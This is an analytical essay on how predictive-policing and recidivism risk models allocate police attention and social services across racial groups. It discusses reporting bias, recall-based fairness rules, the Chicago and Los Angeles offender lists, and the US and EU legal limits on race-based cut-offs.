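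Training a model only on crimes that victims report removes most of the feedback loop, but the bias remains. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey from 2014. Across the city's 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime in the previous six months ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it choose 50 one-square-kilometer hot spots a day.

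Usaquén had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, and the model gave it only a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where victims reported more often, got 26% too many hot spots. A square in one low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model would flag it. The simulated police never changed what victims reported, so no feedback was involved.

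The direction of this bias is hard to guess. In American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims in poorer neighborhoods weren't consistently less likely to call the police, and one study found the highest reporting rate for assaults in which both people were Black. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which modeled Baltimore, notes that the direction could reverse over a longer run. An agency therefore can't assume that the group with more recorded crime has the inflated rate.

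Surveys can help correct the records, but only roughly. When Akpinar and colleagues divided the predictions by each district's reporting rate, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places. A list of people would probably have the same problem, because adjusting a group's prevalence doesn't identify which of its members have unrecorded offenses.

Officers may not correct for differences in crime reporting even when they have the information to do so. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two imaginary neighborhoods had more crime. The captains could see the number of reports and the share of crimes that residents reported. They were right 77% of the time when the neighborhood with more reports also had more crime,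 but only 41% when they had to adjust for reporting rates. Those who ignored reporting rates also tended to override an algorithm that made the adjustment for them.

### Does targeting a group reduce its crime?

So far, extra policing has changed only the records. Supporters of targeting expect it to change behavior, because people are less likely to offend if they think police will catch them. Some economists argue that police use their time best when they search the group with more offenders more heavily, until searches succeed equally often in every group.

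*Against Prediction* (Harcourt, 2008) disputes this. Police with a fixed number of officers can watch one group more closely only by watching everyone else less. Offending may fall in the targeted group, but it may also rise among people who notice that they are being watched less. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) gives the example of American tax officials who singled out drywall contractors and car dealers for audits in the 1990s. Contractors and dealers would have had more reason to pay their taxes, and everyone else would have had slightly less. The paper, which is about counterterrorism, concludes that profiling can succeed in the long run only if the targeted group is "more or equally responsive" to the risk of detection.

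This is another form of the equal-effectiveness assumption. Moving a place from B to A reduces total offenses only if it prevents more offenses in A than it would have in B, whether the place brings a service plan or a police search. As with social services, it matters whether "equally responsive" means that a place prevents the same percentage of offenses in each group or the same number.

To see why, suppose police can search 200 people. If they search 100 in each group, A has 600 offenders and B has 400. In both groups, searching 1% more people reduces the number of offenders by about 0.2%, and searching 1% fewer increases it by about the same percentage. The last column shows what happens if people in A respond only half as strongly to changes in searches.

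| Searches, A / B | Offenders, A / B | Total | Ratio | Total if A responds half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates, 100 / 100 | 600 / 400 | 1,000 | 1.50 | 1,000 |
| Equal recall, 120 / 80 | 579 / 418 | 997 | 1.38 | 1,007 |
| Prevalence-relative, 138 / 62 | 562 / 441 | 1,003 | 1.28 | 1,022 |

When both groups respond by the same percentage, equal recall reduces total crime slightly. The prevalence-relative rule narrows the gap in offending most, but it shifts so many searches from B to A that the rise in B outweighs the fall in A, and total crime is higher than with no targeting. If people in A respond half as strongly as people in B, both rules increase total crime. Harcourt's condition is therefore a little too simple when responsiveness is a percentage, because mild targeting can reduce total crime even if the group with more crime is somewhat less responsive, and equal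 responsiveness doesn't prevent heavy targeting from increasing it.

The gap in offending and the gap in the records can also move in opposite directions. Under the prevalence-relative rule, extra searches might deter some people in A while catching many others whose offenses would otherwise have gone unrecorded. An agency that looked only at its records could then conclude that A was offending more and target it even more. Harcourt describes a related process, the ratchet effect, in which police who target a group catch more of its members, so the group makes up a growing share of the people with records and in prison.

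Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, replies that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. He also thinks the ratchet effect depends on two doubtful assumptions: that targeting deters nobody, and that police make the obvious mistake of gradually increasing their attention to the group with more crime when, by their own logic, they should target only that group from the start.

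His reply is reasonable for a police force that knows how people respond and chooses its targets accordingly. It is less convincing against the prevalence-relative rule, which requires an agency to recalculate its targets from new records each period, something Margalioth says sensible police wouldn't do. In the earlier *Targeting the Majority*, Blumkin and Margalioth (2006) also point out that the people policing would deter aren't necessarily in the group that commits more crime on average. Police who want to reduce crime should look for people who will respond to policing, but these two rules use only prevalence.

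Nobody seems to know how responsive different groups are. Harcourt says the available data on police searches don't measure this, and that police could properly compare groups' underlying offending rates only by searching people at random. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a favorable review, adds that a high success rate for searches is no substitute, because a police department's purpose is to reduce crime, not to conduct successful searches. Moskos, another reviewer, found the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice", a criticism that could also be made of the case for targeting without data on responsiveness.

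### The Chicago and Los Angeles lists

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac report that McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subject List, which used arrest and location data to predict who would be involved in violence.

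Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, evaluated an early version of the list in a 2016 paper, *Predictions Put into Practice*. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who weren't, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested police might be using the list to find suspects. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year had been on it, a recall of less than 1%.

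The extra arrests weren't necessarily mistaken, since some people on the list may well have shot someone. But if detectives look first at people on a list, they will solve more of those people's crimes than other people's. A model trained on these arrests will then rate similar people as even more dangerous, and the gap in the records will grow without any change in who commits shootings.

Chicago later extended its scores to nearly 400,000 people. The department stopped using the program in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticized it in a published review, partly because the scores could count arrests against people even when those arrests never led to a conviction.

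While researchers and the City Attorney's Office were working on their plan to offer social services, the Los Angeles police had their own list. The Chronic Offender Bulletins, part of Operation LASER, listed people for officers to seek out, using the points system described earlier. For some of the time the program ran, people also gained a point each time officers stopped and questioned them. An officer who followed a bulletin could therefore raise a person's score by stopping and questioning them, even if they had done nothing wrong.

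In a 2019 audit, the police department's inspector general found that officers had chosen people for the program inconsistently. Although the program was meant to focus on violent and gun crime, 44% of the people officers labeled chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had never been arrested for a gun offense. The department suspended the bulletins in 2018 and ended LASER in 2019.

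Neither list followed a recall rule, and neither evaluation measured recall by race, so the evaluations can't show what either rule would have done if police had applied it. They do show that d can be above zero. Being selected apparently led to more arrests in Chicago, and in Los Angeles it could lead directly to a higher score.

### Rules on predicting individual crime in 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban generally does not cover predictions of where crime will happen.

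The word "solely" leaves room for argument about whether the ban covers systems that combine a profile with a person's record or an officer's judgment. Because the ban depends on how an agency makes the prediction rather than on what it does next, an agency in Europe can't assume that a risk model is lawful just because the people selected would get help instead of surveillance.

Britain has no equivalent ban. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have long used statistical scores for the risk of reoffending. In a 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International counted 11 British police forces that had used tools to predict who might commit crimes and 32 that had used tools to predict where crime would occur. The same year, the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice had been studying whether official data could help predict who would kill. The ministry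 said the project was only for research. In 2026, it proposed using machine learning to provide early support for children. That program would count as supportive as long as police didn't also use the scores to decide whom to watch.

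## Which rule is fairer, and may a public agency use it?

Even if a program only helps people and works equally well for everyone, the two recall rules would divide the help differently, and no calculation or trial can determine which division is fair. That depends partly on whether an agency thinks it should treat two people alike because they have the same risk or because they will both return. American law also limits the choice, because an agency that sets a separate cut-off for each racial group is using race to decide who gets help.

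### The same risk, the same treatment

Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a single cut-off, most fully in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that fairness depends on whether the last person selected from one group was about as risky as the last person selected from the other. By that test, an agency can apply the same cut-off to everyone even if recall differs between the groups.

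One example, based on records from Broward County, Florida, assumes that a court should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalizing the false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. A person with a 20% risk would then go to jail or go home depending on race. Equal recall can have a similar effect in a supportive program. An agency might prepare a plan for a man with a 60% chance of returning but pass over a man from another group with a 65% chance, who could fairly ask why.

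But a single cut-off treats people alike only if the scores reflect their real risks. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a bank that judges applicants by zip code alone, not income or credit history. The bank's scores could be right on average for every group, and it could still turn away reliable borrowers in poor areas. If the record-matching software in Los Angeles failed to connect a man's cases, his score would be too low, and a single cut-off would treat him as low-risk. Nobody has shown that this explains the low recall for Hispanic people, but an office would need to rule it out before calling its single cut-off fair.

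The paper defends single cut-offs but accepts that a bank might use different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. This is close to the reasoning behind the prevalence-relative rule.

### The same need, the same chance

Defenders of equal recall argue that people who will return all need help, and that none of them chose how much the government's records reveal about them. If the program reaches 0.8% of returners in one group and 0.5% in another, people with the same need have different chances of getting help because the model predicts returns better in one group.

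Equal recall gives returners in different groups the same chance of a place only on average. A returner near the top of a group's list is certain to get a place, and one far down the list has no chance. Equal recall removes the difference between groups but leaves these much larger differences within each group. Only a lottery would give individuals an equal chance, and it would waste most of the places on people who were never going to return.

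An agency can also equalize error rates by making its predictions worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* equalizes false positive rates in the Broward County data by discarding information about Black defendants until their scores are barely better than random. Algorithm 1 avoids this because it keeps the ranking within each group. An agency that reports only equal recall could still hide a bad model, so it should report each group's precision too.

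### More help where returning is more common

Supporters of the prevalence-relative rule want the help given to narrow the existing recidivism gap between groups. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the need to treat groups differently may be greater where counteracting historical inequities is a compelling social goal.

In the version with 228 places, recall was 0.66% for white returners and 1.04% for Black returners. The main objection to the rule is that it treats individuals differently because of their group's average. A white man and a Black man could have the same addiction, number of arrests and risk score, and only the Black man could get a plan, because other white people return less often.

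In that version, everyone on the original list would have kept their place, so the white man can complain only that he had no share in the extra places. He would have a stronger complaint in the 150-place version, where he could have lost a place to someone else.

Supporters of proportional recall can reply that equal recall isn't neutral, because it carries past disadvantage forward. If police arrested people in group A more often for the same conduct, or old convictions kept them from getting jobs and housing, group A has more returners today. Under equal recall, the ratio between the groups' return rates lasts as long as those causes do. The gap itself may also matter. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, note that high incarceration rates can weaken whole communities and feed cycles of crime and poverty. Preventing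 a return in a group with many returners might therefore help more people than preventing one elsewhere.

The reply is reasonable as an argument about groups, but it doesn't fully answer the white man. Even if his group's lower prevalence reflects an advantage, that advantage evidently did not protect him, since he keeps returning to jail. The argument about communities also supports favoring particular neighborhoods more directly than favoring a race.

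The program's size also matters, because a large program might narrow the gap enough to justify treating some individuals less favorably. In Los Angeles, the difference in treatment would have affected everyone near a cut-off, but the effect on the gap would have been too small to detect.

### Choosing by results

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, would have agencies compare the likely results of different allocations instead of adopting a rule about error rates. Officials first say what they value, and an algorithm then finds the affordable allocation with the highest score:

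score = value of the outcomes − weight × differences in spending between groups

The weight expresses how much the officials care about equal spending. At zero, they care only about outcomes.

Their example is a program in Santa Clara County, California, that gives a public defender's clients free rides to court. Rides cost more for people who live far from the courthouse, as many Vietnamese clients do. The researchers assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who got a ride attended court. If the county used $80,000 to prevent as many missed court dates as possible, it would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Officials who disliked that difference could increase the weight and see how many more people would miss court.

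Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also asked 136 Americans about an imaginary county where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances in order to give more rides to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, who made up half the population, but answers varied widely within each party. The survey was small and wasn't about recidivism, so an agency can't use it to determine which recall rule the public would prefer. Still, the answers suggest that many people want a compromise that no simple rule provides.

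The approach turns a dispute about definitions into a more concrete choice. In the earlier example where help works less well in group A, the prevalence-relative rule prevents two fewer returns per period than equal recall and leaves a recidivism ratio of 1.51 instead of 1.53. Officials can ask whether the slightly lower ratio is worth two more returns per period. Many would probably say no, including some who like the prevalence-relative rule in principle.

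Deciding whose preferences count is difficult. A majority might give little weight to a small group, whose members would then have no guarantee of help. Equal recall at least gives every group a claim to help that officials can't vote away. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unwilling to state preferences about race openly. Their method also requires good estimates of who benefits, which few justice programs have.

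### Choosing a fairer model instead

An agency could try to avoid separate cut-offs by choosing a less accurate model with more equal recall. Rodolfa and colleagues argue that this makes the same trade-off less openly. Someone who would have had a place under the more accurate model loses it for the sake of equity. The agency had data showing that this person was at higher risk and chose not to use it.

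They are right about the effect on that person. Separate cut-offs are also easier to examine, because the agency has to write down how many places each group gets and can calculate how many more returners it misses as a result. Choosing a different model can hide the same decision in a technical report. But the two methods may differ legally, because a model that ignores race can apply one standard to everyone. A court might still ask why the agency chose that model.

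### The dispute over *Ricci v. DeStefano*

Legal scholars who write about algorithms have disagreed about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Court ruled that throwing out the results was itself discrimination under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The city could have defended its decision only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for the exam's unequal effects.

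*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) concludes that agencies may be legally barred from correcting an algorithm after discovering unequal results. It therefore advises agencies to design for nondiscrimination from the start, since the Supreme Court accepted New Haven's efforts to design a fair exam before anyone took it.

Rodolfa and colleagues report that several scholars, including Pauline Kim and Jason Bent, read the case differently. These scholars think the harm came from taking away a benefit people had already earned, and that an agency can still improve a procedure for future decisions. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in 2013, when it allowed Buffalo, New York, to replace a police promotion exam. The court said the change would be lawful even if the city partly wanted more racially balanced results.

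The second reading seems to fit a program like the one in Los Angeles better. People don't prepare to be placed on a list of high-risk people, and most would never know the list existed. An office that changed its method before drawing up the next list would not be going back on a plan it had promised.

But this dispute is mainly about when an agency may make a correction, and it doesn't settle whether the correction may use race. Bent (2020) explains in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* that since 1991 Title VII has banned different cut-off scores by race on employment tests, even when an employer has a good reason for them. Algorithm 1 produces cut-offs of this kind. The ban doesn't apply to social services, but an agency that used either recall rule to choose job applicants by test score would probably break the law.

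### Equal protection since 2023

As part of the government, a city attorney's office must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. When a government sorts individuals by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and uses race no more than necessary. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably see many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". College admissions cases already required individual consideration and barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever the weights were for.

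The law became stricter in June 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The Court found the universities' goals too vague to measure and objected that the programs had no logical end point. It also stressed that places were limited, so favoring some applicants because of race meant disfavoring others. Lower courts soon applied this reasoning to public programs outside education. In 2024, a federal judge in Texas ordered the Minority Business Development Agency, which advises business owners, to stop using race to decide who qualified for its services.

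Both recall rules would probably fail this test if an agency used them to set cut-offs by race. Their goals are easy to measure, which counts in their favor, but places are scarce and a person's race would determine the score they need. The Court accepts remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination as a compelling reason, but not remedying the effects of discrimination in society. An agency would have to prove who had discriminated and show how the cut-offs repaired the harm, and a difference in recidivism rates doesn't establish either.

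Another problem with the prevalence-relative rule is that the agency would have to keep favoring the same group for as long as background rates differ. Equal recall doesn't aim to close the gap in background rates, but it also requires separate cut-offs for as long as the model finds returners more easily in one group than in another.

Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that lawyers often wrongly assume that any algorithm that takes account of race needs special justification. Some efforts to reduce bias do not classify people by race, so they don't trigger strict scrutiny. Her article predates the 2023 ruling, but the distinction is still useful. An office can presumably measure recall by race, investigate why its model misses Hispanic returners, and repair its record matching, while applying the same cut-off to everyone. It is much harder to argue that a separate cut-off for each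 race isn't a racial classification.

The Constitution doesn't require equal recall either. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone don't make a policy unconstitutional. They also cite cases going back to 1920 that require governments to treat "similarly situated" people alike. That could mean two people with the same risk or two people who will both return. A court would probably compare people by what the agency knew when it drew up the list, which favors the single cut-off.

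Separate cut-offs are easier to defend for groups defined by sex or age than for those defined by race, because courts apply less demanding tests to distinctions based on sex or age. Bent mentions a 2016 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed a physical test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites a Wisconsin ruling from the same year that accepted the use of sex in a recidivism score. Neither case was about recall, but an agency that wants to reach more women or young adults has more legal freedom than one that wants to reach more people of a particular race.

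### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Federal rules used to give agencies a reason to worry about unequal recall. The Justice Department barred organizations it funded from using methods with unjustified unequal effects on racial groups, even unintentional ones. Lawyers call such effects "disparate impact". A list that missed many Hispanic returners could have led to a federal investigation.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations for funding recipients. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. An order or regulation can't repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provisions in Title VII remain. Some states, including California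 and Illinois, have broader disparate-impact laws.

Under these changes, an agency can still measure a gap in recall, but it faces less federal pressure to close it. Under *Ricci*, an employer can justify a race-conscious correction with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An agency that provides services now faces less federal liability, which weakens any similar defense it might raise.

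### California's Racial Justice Act

California has moved in the other direction for criminal cases. Sutton (2025), in *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination*, explains that the state passed its Racial Justice Act in 2020 in response to *McCleskey v. Kemp*. In that 1987 case, the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite a study of Georgia cases which found that, after controlling for more than 200 other factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death. The California law lets defendants use statistics to challenge their charges or sentences without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. They must show that people who engaged in similar conduct and are similarly situated are treated significantly differently across racial groups.

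A judge in Contra Costa County considered data from about 90 gang-related murder cases. Prosecutors had been more likely to add charges that carry heavier penalties when the defendant was Black. When the prosecutors couldn't give a race-neutral explanation, the judge dismissed those charges against four men.

The act covers charges, convictions and sentences, so being left off a list for social services may not be enough for a claim. But the Los Angeles plans could lead to diversion or a more favorable plea agreement. Sutton recommends comparing the people who enter a process with those who emerge from it. Here, that would mean comparing everyone who returned with a new case to those who received a plan, which is very close to comparing recall.

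By this measure, a single cut-off that misses Hispanic returners could help a Hispanic defendant show unequal treatment. The prevalence-relative rule could help a white defendant do the same, because the act protects people of every race. Equal recall would be safest, although the law requires comparing similar defendants, not just whole groups. With so few plans, the statistics might also be too weak to support any claim.

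The act therefore gives a prosecutor's office a reason to measure recall by race and look into any gap. But as a state law, it can't authorize racial cut-offs, which the federal Constitution forbids. California's separate ban on racial preferences covers public employment, education and contracting, so it probably doesn't apply to a service program for defendants.

### Need, housing or neighborhood instead of race

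Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that agencies that can't use race might consider geography or socioeconomic status. An office could apply either recall rule across neighborhoods, or across groups with and without stable housing. Courts have so far been fairly receptive to such substitutes for race. For one year, Boston assigned most places at its selective public schools by zip code, partly to make the schools more diverse. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

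The legal question is still open, however. The Supreme Court does not endorse a lower court's decision by declining to hear the case, and two justices objected to declining this one. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned organizations that receive federal money against using neutral criteria as stand-ins for race, including choosing areas because of their racial makeup. An agency is legally safer if it has a non-racial reason for using a criterion. Homelessness is a good candidate if homeless people return more often and the program can help them find housing.

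How much such a substitute narrows the racial gap depends on who the returners are. Suppose 18% of people without stable housing return, compared with 2% of everyone else, regardless of race. Each group has 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 in group A and 1,250 in group B lack stable housing. Prevalence is then 6% in group A and 4% in group B, as before. The next table assumes that the program reaches 100 returners, that help works half the time, and that within each housing category the model finds returners equally well in both racial groups.

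| | Returners reached, A / B | Recidivism ratio after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall, by race or by housing | 60 / 40 | 1.50 |
| Prevalence-relative, by housing | 66 / 34 | 1.48 |
| Prevalence-relative, by race | 69 / 31 | 1.47 |

Applying the prevalence-relative rule to housing shifts help for about six returners to group A, compared with nine when the agency applies it to race. The housing rule favors group A because 75% of its returners lack stable housing, compared with 56% of group B's. If those shares were equal, favoring people without stable housing would leave the racial ratio at 1.5. If the share were higher in group B, the ratio would grow. An agency can compare the shares before it adopts a substitute, provided its past records include housing status.

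A substitute may also fail to fix the problem that Rodolfa and colleagues found first. If the model misses Hispanic returners in every neighborhood and at every level of need, regrouping people by neighborhood or need won't help the office find them, and it would need better data or a better model.

The objection about group averages also remains. A man with a home and an addiction would have less chance of a plan than an equally risky man without a home, because other people with homes return less often. But the office could tell him that the other man needs somewhere to live and that the program can help that man find a home. It could not give him such a reason if it had used race.
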